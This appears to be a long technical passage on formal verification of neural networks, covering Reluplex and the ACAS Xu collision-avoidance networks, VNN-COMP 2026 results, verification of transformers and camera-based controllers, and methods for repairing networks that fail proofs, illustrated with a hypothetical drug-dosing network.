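In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks more than ten times larger than those verified earlier. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware would not have enough memory. Engineers trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, and these needed less than 3 megabytes. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out faults between the tested points.

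Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. The engineers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

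Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to handle ReLU. It gives each neuron one variable for its incoming sum and another for its output, and lets the two temporarily violate the ReLU relation. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network whose output equals its input for inputs from 0 to 1, asking whether the output can be at least 0.5.

1. All variables start at 0, so the output is too low. The algorithm raises it to 0.5.
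2. To produce this output, one neuron must output 0.5, but its incoming sum is still 0. The algorithm raises the sum to 0.5.
3. That sum requires a network input of 0.5. The other neuron then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0.
4. All the rules now hold, and the algorithm has found its answer without considering any neuron as on or off separately.

Reluplex splits on a neuron only after five attempts to repair it. It also tightens the ranges of its variables as it goes. The researchers often found that after it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the ranges fixed all the others as on or off.

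The Reluplex paper first compares Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, on eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each. Two of the SMT solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Gurobi answered three, each in about a second, but timed out whenever it had to split the problem into cases. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

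They then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The times below are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
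| 3. If the intruder is ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| 4. The same if the intruder is ahead and moving away at a lower speed | 42 | All proved | 3 |
| 5. If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
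| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" (a different network from 6) | 1 | Proved | 6 |

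In property 1, "distant and much slower" means that the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more.

The networks violated property 2 because they strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers report that this behavior was later judged acceptable, so the fault lay in the specification. For property 8, Reluplex found a violating input, for which the network's output differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown such a difference, and the plan was to retrain the network.

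These proofs cover only the advice, not whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. They also acknowledge that Reluplex rounds its arithmetic, so its proofs are not fully guaranteed.

### Why some questions take so long

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks and linear requirements. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose answers are quick to check.

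The first fact is easy to see, since checking a counterexample only means running the network on it. For the second, the researchers turned a famously hard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to find true or false values for the variables that satisfy them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One neuron can then evaluate a condition with three parts a, b and c:

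1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

This gives 0 if all three parts are 0, and 1 otherwise. "Not z" is 1 − z. If the network adds up the results for 50 conditions, the sum reaches 50 only if all of them hold. Inputs between 0 and 1 would break this, but they can be excluded by requiring, for example, that x − max(0, 2x − 1) be zero for each input x, which happens only when x is 0 or 1. So any tool that could quickly decide whether this network's output can reach 50 could also quickly solve the puzzle. Nobody has found a method that solves all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists.

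This result is about the worst case, and real networks are often much easier to verify. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, but Reluplex needed only about 37,000 splits per network on average for property 1. Most patterns are impossible or irrelevant to the property.

Proofs also become much harder as the operating range widens, because more neurons are left unstable. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around several points and varied how far the inputs could move. For one of these points, a proof took 6 seconds when each input could move by up to 0.01, and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) when it could move by up to 0.1. A developer therefore cannot predict the running time from the size of the network alone, and a proof that times out on a wide range may still finish on a narrower one.

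A proof by branch and bound cannot be checked quickly, unlike a counterexample. It may have tens of thousands of pieces, and it is valid only if the tool handled every one correctly.

### How current tools combine these methods

The tool that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines most of these methods. Its developers describe it in the report by Ladner and colleagues. It computes linear bounds on a GPU and optimises the slopes α in all layers together. If the bounds do not settle the question, it splits on neurons and uses the multipliers β to account for each split. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states, such as two particular neurons both being on.

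For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming, with tight ranges from α-CROWN for l and u. In 2021 experiments on some small networks, Wang and colleagues had already spent up to 80% of the time budget using mixed-integer programming to calculate ranges for the neurons inside, before switching to branch and bound. They found the tighter ranges worth the time.

Other tools also use exact methods where they help. NNV first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and finally uses exact analysis if the network allows it. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from satisfiability solving. When a combination of on and off neurons leads to a contradiction, the tool records the cause so that it can skip other combinations with the same flaw. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, a type common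 in image recognition.

Exact encodings of this kind depend on ReLU being made of straight pieces. Some networks instead use smooth curves, such as the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. CROWN can handle these because it bounds the curve with straight lines above and below, and α,β-CROWN can split the curve into shorter sections so that the lines fit more closely.

The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test. In 2017, Reluplex used about ten days of computing time on the 166 questions it settled. The 2026 competition included 186 questions about the same system and allowed six hours for all of them, or about two minutes each.

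## Which networks and limits today's tools can handle

The broadest evidence on scale comes from the yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the organisers ran thirteen tools on 3,373 questions in the main track, each pairing a network with a requirement. The time limit averaged about 2 minutes 20 seconds per question, ranging from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for a large image network. Developers chose among three rented machines of equal cost, and ten of the thirteen tools ran on one with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU).

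The questions came in 24 sets, called benchmarks. On each benchmark, the best tool scored 100 and the others scored in proportion, so the maximum total was 2,400. In the table, "settled" means the tool gave a correct proof or counterexample.

| Place | Tool | Score | Settled, of 3,373 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 94% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92% |
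| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78% |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59% |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46% |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when seven tools competed on 16 main-track benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The runner-up in 2026 was new, and AI wrote it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers, who include Bak, recorded no wrong answers from it.

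SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that looks for a counterexample, then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, but never splits the question into smaller ones. Its 46% result gives a rough idea of how much a developer can settle without specialist knowledge or much computing power.

The winner's 94% depends on the mix of questions in the benchmarks, so it can't be read as the chance that the tool will settle a new question. Almost a third of the questions concern small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of these but only 91% of the rest. The developers also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and many tune their tools to those benchmarks. But the people who proposed several of the image benchmarks made them harder by removing questions that simple bounds could settle. Of the 209 questions that α,β-CROWN left open, 206 concern networks that classify images or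 find objects in them.

### The aircraft networks, nine years later

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47.

In 2017, Reluplex took about 2.7 hours per network to prove property 1 and timed out on four of the 45 networks. PyRAT now proves it for all 45 in under three seconds each. Part of the gain comes from newer hardware, but the methods also matter. SuperSimple, which uses good bounds but no splitting, settled only 92 of the 186 questions.

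The 2026 competition also included a new set of 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. Four tools found a counterexample to every one. A faster tool finds such failures sooner, but the developer still has to change the network or the requirement.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The number of parameters in a network (its weights and biases) is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible, as the results for α,β-CROWN on eight of the benchmarks show.

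| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What one question covers | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | A ring-shaped region of states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A range of aircraft encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
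| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | A range of positions and headings | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | Changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16, an image classifier, is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its requirements. Each requirement states that the label of one particular photograph stays the same when selected pixels change slightly, with the selection ranging from one pixel to the entire picture. The proofs do not cover any other photographs. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, yet 77 of their 200 requirements remained unresolved.

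The quadrotor controller is smaller still, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about it. The next best tool, NNV, found nine counterexamples but proved nothing. Each question is about the controller's stability over a region of states rather than around one example.

The safety certificates come closest to a requirement that covers a whole operating range. A certificate is a small network that marks the states from which a controlled system can stay safe. The tool has to prove that, throughout a bounded space of states, every marked state respects the safety constraint and the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. Three tools settled all 12 questions, but the systems have only two to six state variables.

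Most verification algorithms handle only local questions, about inputs near one fixed input, according to *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* by Fink, Adiego and colleagues. They write that the best tools have handled networks with tens of thousands of ReLU neurons and images as inputs. That figure does not apply to requirements that cover the whole input range.

A dose limit has to hold over the whole operating range, so a dosing network is best compared with small controllers. The *Vancomycert* dosing network has five inputs, like an ACAS Xu network, and somewhat fewer neurons and parameters. A developer of a dosing network this size has good reason to expect that current tools can determine whether its output stays within a fixed limit. The same expectation does not extend to a network that chooses a dose from a scan.

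### What makes a question hard

More inputs make a network harder to verify. Suppose a tool can get tight enough bounds on a dosing network only by cutting each input's range into 38 pieces. One input gives 38 cases to check, but five give 38⁵, or about 79 million, which would take two and a half years at one second each. Good tools cut only where they have to and check many pieces at once on a GPU, so five or six inputs are often manageable, unlike the thousands in an image.

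The width of the range also matters. In the dosing network from the previous section, each unit of the neuron Q = max(0, 20 − c) lowers the dose by 20 mg. To find the lowest possible dose, the tool replaces Q with a straight line above it.

- If c lies between 25 and 27 mg/L, Q is always off and the line is exact.
- If c lies between 19 and 21, the line is too high by at most 0.5, which makes the bound on the dose too low by at most 10 mg.
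- If c lies between 0 and 40, the line is too high by up to 10, and the error in the dose can reach 200 mg.

In a deep network these errors also widen the ranges of later neurons, so they can grow much faster than the input range does.

The example also shows how verification is affected by unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the range and off for others. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University isolated this effect in a benchmark called ReluSplitter. Their program rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same requirement harder to prove. Of 120 questions about original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 120, PyRAT settled 94 and NNV settled 57. Two networks that give every patient the same dose can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

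Memory is another limit. Bound propagation stores coefficients that relate neurons to inputs. For 100,000 neurons and the 150,528 inputs of a VGG16 image, a full table would hold about 15 billion numbers. At four bytes each, that is 60 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of the competition's GPU. Tools avoid storing the full table where the network's structure allows it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard implementations still need their matrices to fit on one processor. It adapts methods from the training of large AI models to spread the work over several processors, which helps with memory but does not reduce the number of cases to split.

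Tools can also prove few requirements because the network violates many of them. No tool proved any requirement for the traffic-sign networks, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45, so better tools could prove at most the remaining nine.

### Transformers

Language models and many image models are transformers. Their central operation, attention, is harder to bound than a ReLU layer because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, whereas a ReLU layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. For example, if c is between 0 and 40, both factors of c × (40 − c) are between 0 and 40, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1,600, but the product never exceeds 400. Attention also uses exponentials and division, and each needs its own approximation.

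The competition's two vision transformers are tiny, with two and three layers and three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) in each layer. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the benchmark, replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. The networks sort small pictures into ten classes with about 60% accuracy. The property to be proved is local robustness, which means that changing pixel values by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale never changes the predicted class. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images, Vibecheck for 111 and PyRAT for 70.

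A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs caution. The proposers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would probably also score 200. The next best result was 123, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

For GPT-style language models, researchers have proved statements about individual layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied simplified networks trained to imitate one layer of a language model and show which concepts that layer uses. An auditor who relies on such a stand-in needs to know that it matches the real layer. For a given sentence, Ladner and Althoff built a continuous set around the internal values that arise at each layer when words are replaced with synonyms. They then used a verifier to find a number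 δ such that, for every point in the set, the stand-in's output differs from the real layer's by at most δ in each coordinate.

For one kind of stand-in at the first layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose internal values have 768 coordinates, the gap δ was typically below 1. This is not small, because replacing words with synonyms moved the model's own internal values by about as much. The gap grew so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the interpretations mean anything. They handled each layer separately because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so no proof covers the whole computation from input sentence to output.

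*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise aims to extend findings about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on larger GPT models under the name ZonoGPT. The GPT-2 proofs describe parts of the model's internal computation and establish no limit on what it may write, such as a maximum dose it may recommend.

Some researchers instead verify a small network that classifies a language model's output. In the competition's sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons sorts these into two classes. One version covers medical queries, where a wrong classification could let a chatbot give harmful advice. The benchmark's proposers rewrote each sentence with misspellings, changed words and paraphrases, then took the smallest box containing the resulting numbers. The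 tool has to prove that the network assigns the right class to every point in the box.

α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these 1,080 requirements and found counterexamples to the other 662. Neither result is quite about sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers the rewritten sentences and the points between them, but a new paraphrase could fall outside the box, because nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

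### When the input is a camera image

The operating range of a dosing network is a short list of limits, such as 50 to 100 kg. Nobody can write such a list for every image that a camera on a runway might take. If the range allows every pixel any value, nearly all the images in it are noise, and a requirement about runways means nothing for them. A formula that picked out exactly the real runway images would have to solve the recognition problem that developers train networks to solve. Medical scans raise the same difficulty.

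Checking small changes around stored images avoids the problem but covers only those images. Another approach calculates what the camera would see. For the MetaRoom benchmark, researchers made detailed three-dimensional maps of rooms and worked out the range of values each pixel could take as the camera moves or turns slightly. The network has to keep recognising the same object throughout the movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 such requirements and found counterexamples to six, but the movements are minute, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree.

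A third approach replaces the camera with a generative network, which produces artificial images. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced a controller that uses camera images to keep an aircraft moving along a taxiway, and the aircraft-taxiing benchmark builds on that controller.

1. A generative network learns to produce taxiway images from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the error in its heading. The other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, stand for changes in the surroundings.
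2. The researchers connect the generator's output to the controller's input. The result is a single network with four inputs, and the image is now an intermediate step inside it.
3. They divide the possible positions and headings into regions and choose a simple linear formula for each one.
4. The tool has to prove that, within a region, the controller's output stays within a fixed margin of the formula.

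α,β-CROWN and seven other tools proved 59 of the 60 requirements and found a counterexample to the last. A proof about the aircraft's path can then use the formulas and their margins instead of the network.

The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If its training images all showed a dry taxiway in daylight, it may be unable to produce snow or a dirty lens at any setting of the four numbers. Even in good weather, a real image will differ from the generated one for the same position, and the proof covers that difference only if the requirement includes it.

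A related benchmark shows that failures are also hard to interpret. Its generator network draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate should match the requested distance within a margin. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 requirements and found counterexamples to 12. For each counterexample, a developer still has to find out whether the second network estimated the distance incorrectly or the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place.

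## What to do when the proof fails

A failed proof leaves the developer with either a counterexample or a result of "unknown". If there is a counterexample, the developer has to change the network, the requirement or the operating range. An unknown result does not show whether anything is wrong, so the developer has to investigate further before deciding what to change.

### Working through a counterexample

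Suppose training had given the example network a first weight of 55 instead of 45:

dose = 55 × P − 20 × Q

As before, P is max(0, 40 − c), Q is max(0, 20 − c), the sensor is perfect and the limit is 2,000 − 50c mg. At c = 20 mg/L the network recommends 1,100 mg, a dose that is 100 mg over the limit and would raise the patient's concentration to 42 mg/L.

One counterexample does not show how far the problem extends. Splitting the range at 20, as in branch and bound, gives the exact margin on each side:

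- From 0 to 20 mg/L the margin is 200 − 15c, which is negative above 13.3.
- From 20 to 40 mg/L the margin is 5c − 200, which is negative until c reaches 40.

The network therefore breaks the limit at every concentration from about 13.3 up to 40 mg/L. If the first weight is w, the margin is

(50 − w) × (40 − c) + 20Q

Neither 40 − c nor Q is negative in the operating range, so the limit holds again for any weight of 50 or less. With a weight above 50, it fails between 20 and 40 mg/L, where Q is zero.

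A developer should check a few things before touching the weights.

1. Run the actual software on the counterexample, since the tool may have used slightly different arithmetic.
2. Ask a clinician whether the output is really wrong. The requirement may be at fault instead, as with property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks.
3. Ask whether the input can occur. If it cannot, the operating range is too wide.
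4. Find out how far the violations extend, as above.

### Resolving an unknown verdict

The easiest next step is to run the network on many inputs and look for a counterexample, because a single failure shows that the requirement does not hold. If the search finds none, it is still unknown whether the requirement holds. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked a model that predicts where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. Testing 1.6 billion grid points revealed no violation of one requirement, but a solver found a violation in 0.19 seconds, in a part of the input range narrower than the grid spacing.

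A proof can fail even when testing finds no failures. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) ran a controller for a simulated car 1,000 times without a failure but could not prove it safe. The controller may have had rare faults, or the calculation may have been too rough. The researchers never found out which, because changing the controller in 39 small regions was enough to get a proof.

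If the search finds nothing, the developer can allow more time, use tighter bounds or divide the operating range into parts. Mandal, Newell and colleagues divided the range in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), for a network that steers one spacecraft towards another. They wanted to prove that within a certain number of steps the spacecraft always gets closer or slows down. They began with 25 regions, divided any that timed out, and eventually proved all 71 of the resulting regions. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took over an hour. A developer who runs out of time partway through can still claim that the system meets the requirement in the regions already proved.

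Changing the network can also help. The original spacecraft controller had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, which made verification slow. Mandal and colleagues cut each layer to 20 neurons and replaced a smooth activation function with ReLU. They also changed the training reward, because the old controller sometimes flew away from its target before turning back.

### Repairing from counterexamples

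Many repair methods work in a loop. The verifier finds a counterexample, the developer changes the network so that it handles every counterexample found so far, and the verifier runs again. The loop stops when the verifier proves the requirement.

Suppose the verifier first returns c = 14, where the faulty network recommends 1,310 mg and the limit is 1,300. Lowering the first weight to 54.6 corrects the dose for that input. The verifier then returns c = 20, and correcting that dose means lowering the weight to 50. The third run produces a proof. If the verifier had returned c = 20 first, one repair would have been enough. But if it always returned an input just above the last one, such as 14, then 14.1, then 14.11, the loop might never end.

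Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, proved that the loop can run forever if the verifier may return any counterexample or if the operating range is unbounded. They could not settle whether it always ends for a neural network with a bounded range and a verifier that always returns the worst violation. This mattered little in their experiments, where verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample led to faster repairs than verifiers that looked for the worst one. The latter often needed fewer rounds, but each round took longer.

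A common way to change the network is to add the counterexamples to the training data and train again. Mandal and colleagues did this in a second approach to the spacecraft problem, giving counterexamples more weight than ordinary data. Retraining doesn't require understanding the fault, but it can change the network's behaviour on any input. Kresse and colleagues compared repairs to a cruise controller that picks one action for each small cell of possible speeds and distances. Their method, which patches selected cells, changed the action in about 8% of all cells. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures, along with examples of safe behaviour, changed the action in about 97%.

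### Putting the requirement into training

A developer can also train the network on the requirement itself. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, describe the usual form of the training objective, or loss:

loss = prediction error + λ × penalty for breaking the requirement

For each training example, an automated search looks for the nearby input with the largest penalty. For the dose limit, the penalty could be the number of milligrams over it. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

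This encourages compliance but does not guarantee it. Suppose the training data contain a dose of 1,100 mg at 20 mg/L, where the limit is 1,000 mg, and the prediction error is the squared difference from the recorded dose. With λ = 100, the loss at this input is lowest for a dose of 1,050 mg, which is still an overdose. λ would have to be at least 200 to bring the dose down to 1,000 mg. In a real network, many examples affect the same weights, so there is no such simple threshold.

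How the requirement is turned into a penalty strongly affects how often the trained network meets it. Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers with several translations and used a verifier to measure how often the requirement held around test images. For local robustness on handwritten digits, their own translation reached 46%, with large differences between training runs, while several others stayed at 0%. On a looser requirement, never to confuse footwear with clothing, theirs reached 97% and the next best 31%. A developer could skip the verifier only if a low loss guaranteed that the requirement held. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls this property soundness of the translation.

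### Editing the weights directly

Lowering the example's first weight from 55 to 50 changes one number, and a reviewer can see exactly what the change does. But it also lowers doses that were already within the limit. At c = 0, the dose falls from 1,800 to 1,600 mg, although the limit there is 2,000 mg.

Changing the weight does not always work. With a sensor error of 2 mg/L, no positive weight works at a reading of 38, because the limit there is zero but P is still 2. Changing P to max(0, 38 − m), where m is the reading, fixes the problem in the original network and lowers its dose by 90 mg for most readings.

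In larger networks, the hard part is finding which parameters to change. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, on this task. The study used 18 networks, trained with planted flaws, that decide whether a radiotherapy planning request should go to automated planning or to a physicist. Claude received only the written protocol and each network's 433 parameters. It identified the broken rule in 16 networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters. Fourteen of these repairs broke no correct decisions on about 420,000 test requests. Further training on correctly labelled requests repaired all 18 networks within seconds, but it changed nearly every parameter and in one run broke 2,538 correct decisions.

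The small edits also had risks. Some used weights of 100,000 or more, which overflowed when Nusrat and Nusrat ran the network in 16-bit arithmetic. In most of these cases, the network then sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. The language model was also poor at recognising when a network needed no repair. In one case, when it had run out of time and had to answer, it changed a network that had no planted flaw and broke 2,018 correct decisions.

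### Narrowing the operating range

The faulty network meets the limit from 0 to 13 mg/L, so the developer could leave it unchanged and claim only that range. The proof is simple because the margin, 200 − 15c, shrinks as c rises and is still 5 mg at 13 mg/L. The drawback is that patients with higher concentrations need another source of advice. The system also needs a check that rejects readings outside the range, because the proof does not cover the network's output there.

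### Why every repair needs a new proof

A proof applies to one particular set of weights, so a repaired network needs a new proof. The new proof has to cover every requirement, including those that held before. Suppose the developer lowers the first weight to 30 as a precaution. The network now stays well under the maximum, but a patient with none of the drug in their blood gets 800 mg and reaches only 16 mg/L, below the 20 mg/L needed for treatment to work. Both requirements are met only if the first weight is between 35 and 50.

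Repairs also differ in which inputs their guarantees cover. *WARP* (2026) repairs language classifiers by slightly changing one layer, and gives a guarantee for each example it corrects. In the dosing network, such a guarantee for c = 14 would hold at a weight of 54.6, even though patients at 20 mg/L would still receive too much. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) instead requires a proof that covers every input in a stated box. It notes that rounding can make the running program differ slightly from the proved one, by about 10⁻¹³ for its models. A difference that small could still matter at a weight of exactly 50, where the margin is zero everywhere from 20 to 40 mg/L.

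A repair can also produce a network that the verifier cannot check. Kresse and colleagues tried an existing method that fixes a cruise controller by attaching a small extra network. The repair changed only about 1% of the controller's behaviour, but their verifier did not support the combined design, so they could not certify the result.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training builds the verifier's calculation into training. For each training example, it computes an upper bound on the error over a range of nearby inputs, often by interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to reduce this bound. This trains the network to behave well across the range and also makes simple bounds on its outputs tight.

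A network's form affects how tightly interval arithmetic can bound its output. The original dosing network has a largest dose of 1,400 mg, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1,800 mg because it treats P and Q as independent. A simpler network, dose = 35 × P, has the same largest dose, and interval arithmetic finds it exactly. If the requirement were a cap of 1,400 mg, certified training would tend to produce the simpler network. The drawback is a less suitable dose at other inputs, for example 700 mg instead of 900 mg at 20 mg/L.

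Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University produced with recent certified training methods. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small pictures and TinyImageNet has 200. Certified accuracy here is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness within 1,000 seconds per image.

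| Images | Largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
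| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Networks lose a lot of accuracy when they must be robust to larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy falls from 83.54% to 57.19% when the permitted change rises from 2/255 to 8/255.

Of the 60,000 questions, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing time in total. These timeouts make the networks hard to compare. At 2/255, it is still unknown whether the wide or the standard network is more robust. The wide one has the lower certified accuracy, but it would reach 74.6% if every open question turned out to be provable, against 72.6% for the standard one.

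### Building in a direction

Some designs satisfy a requirement whatever training does to the weights. Monotonicity is the simplest case. P and Q never rise as the concentration rises, so a dose computed as their sum with non-negative weights never rises either. A developer can keep the weights non-negative during training.

The sign rule excludes some good networks. The original network breaks it by subtracting 20 × Q, yet its dose always falls as the concentration rises, by 25 mg for each extra mg/L below 20 mg/L and by 45 mg above that. With non-negative weights on P and Q, the dose could never fall faster at high concentrations than at low ones.

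Monotonicity also cannot replace a limit. The faulty network with a weight of 55 is perfectly monotone and still gives overdoses. Kumar's earthquake study measured how much this matters, using models built from decision trees and data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. It set four requirements:

- If the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, the model does not predict sliding.
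- Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- If the site is over 2.5 km from a free face (an open edge such as a riverbank) and the shaking is weak, the model does not predict sliding.
- The same holds if the ground is also flat.

A standard model was right for 82.5% of test sites but violated all four requirements. Kumar then retrained it with monotone constraints on groundwater depth, distance to a riverbank and shaking. The retrained model met the requirement about shaking but still violated the other three, and its accuracy fell to 69.3%. The constraints set the direction of each effect, but they could not stop being close to the riverbank from outweighing deep groundwater.

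A different type of tree model, with constraints on all four inputs, met three requirements and was 67.2% accurate. It narrowly failed the groundwater requirement, giving a 50.3% chance of sliding at a depth of 5.003 metres. Always predicting "no slide" would be right for about 58% of the sites, so the constraints removed much of what the model had learned.

### Building in a limit

A final layer can enforce a limit by changing any forbidden output to an allowed one. For the dose limit, the layer outputs the smaller of the network's dose and 2000 − 50c. At 20 mg/L, it reduces the faulty network's dose from 1,100 mg to 1,000 mg. Separate software could make the same correction after training, but a built-in layer is active during training, so the network's weights adapt to it.

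Designs differ in the limits they accept. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) distinguishes fixed limits, such as a cap of 1,200 mg, from limits that depend on the input, such as 2000 − 50c. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, handle any number of limits of the second kind, provided that each is linear in the outputs:

A(x) × y ≤ b(x)

Here x is the input, y is the list of outputs, and A and b can vary with x. A system that recommends doses of two drugs could use this form to cap their weighted total, with a lower cap for patients with weak kidneys. If the network's output breaks a limit, the layer calculates candidate outputs that lie exactly on one or more of the limits. Of the candidates that satisfy every limit, it chooses the one nearest to the network's output. The number of candidates grows from three with one output and three limits to up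 to 616,665 with ten outputs and twenty limits.

The guarantee holds only if every input has at least one allowed output. With a sensor error of 2 mg/L, the dosing system would have no allowed output at readings above 38.

Nonlinear limits, such as a cap on the product of two interacting doses, need other methods. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) corrects the output in repeated small steps. Under certain mathematical conditions, this brings any violation below a tolerance chosen by the developer, who should set the limit slightly lower to allow for that tolerance. None of these layers can enforce monotonicity or local robustness, because those requirements compare the outputs for different inputs and each layer processes only one input at a time.

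## From one safe dose to a safe course of treatment

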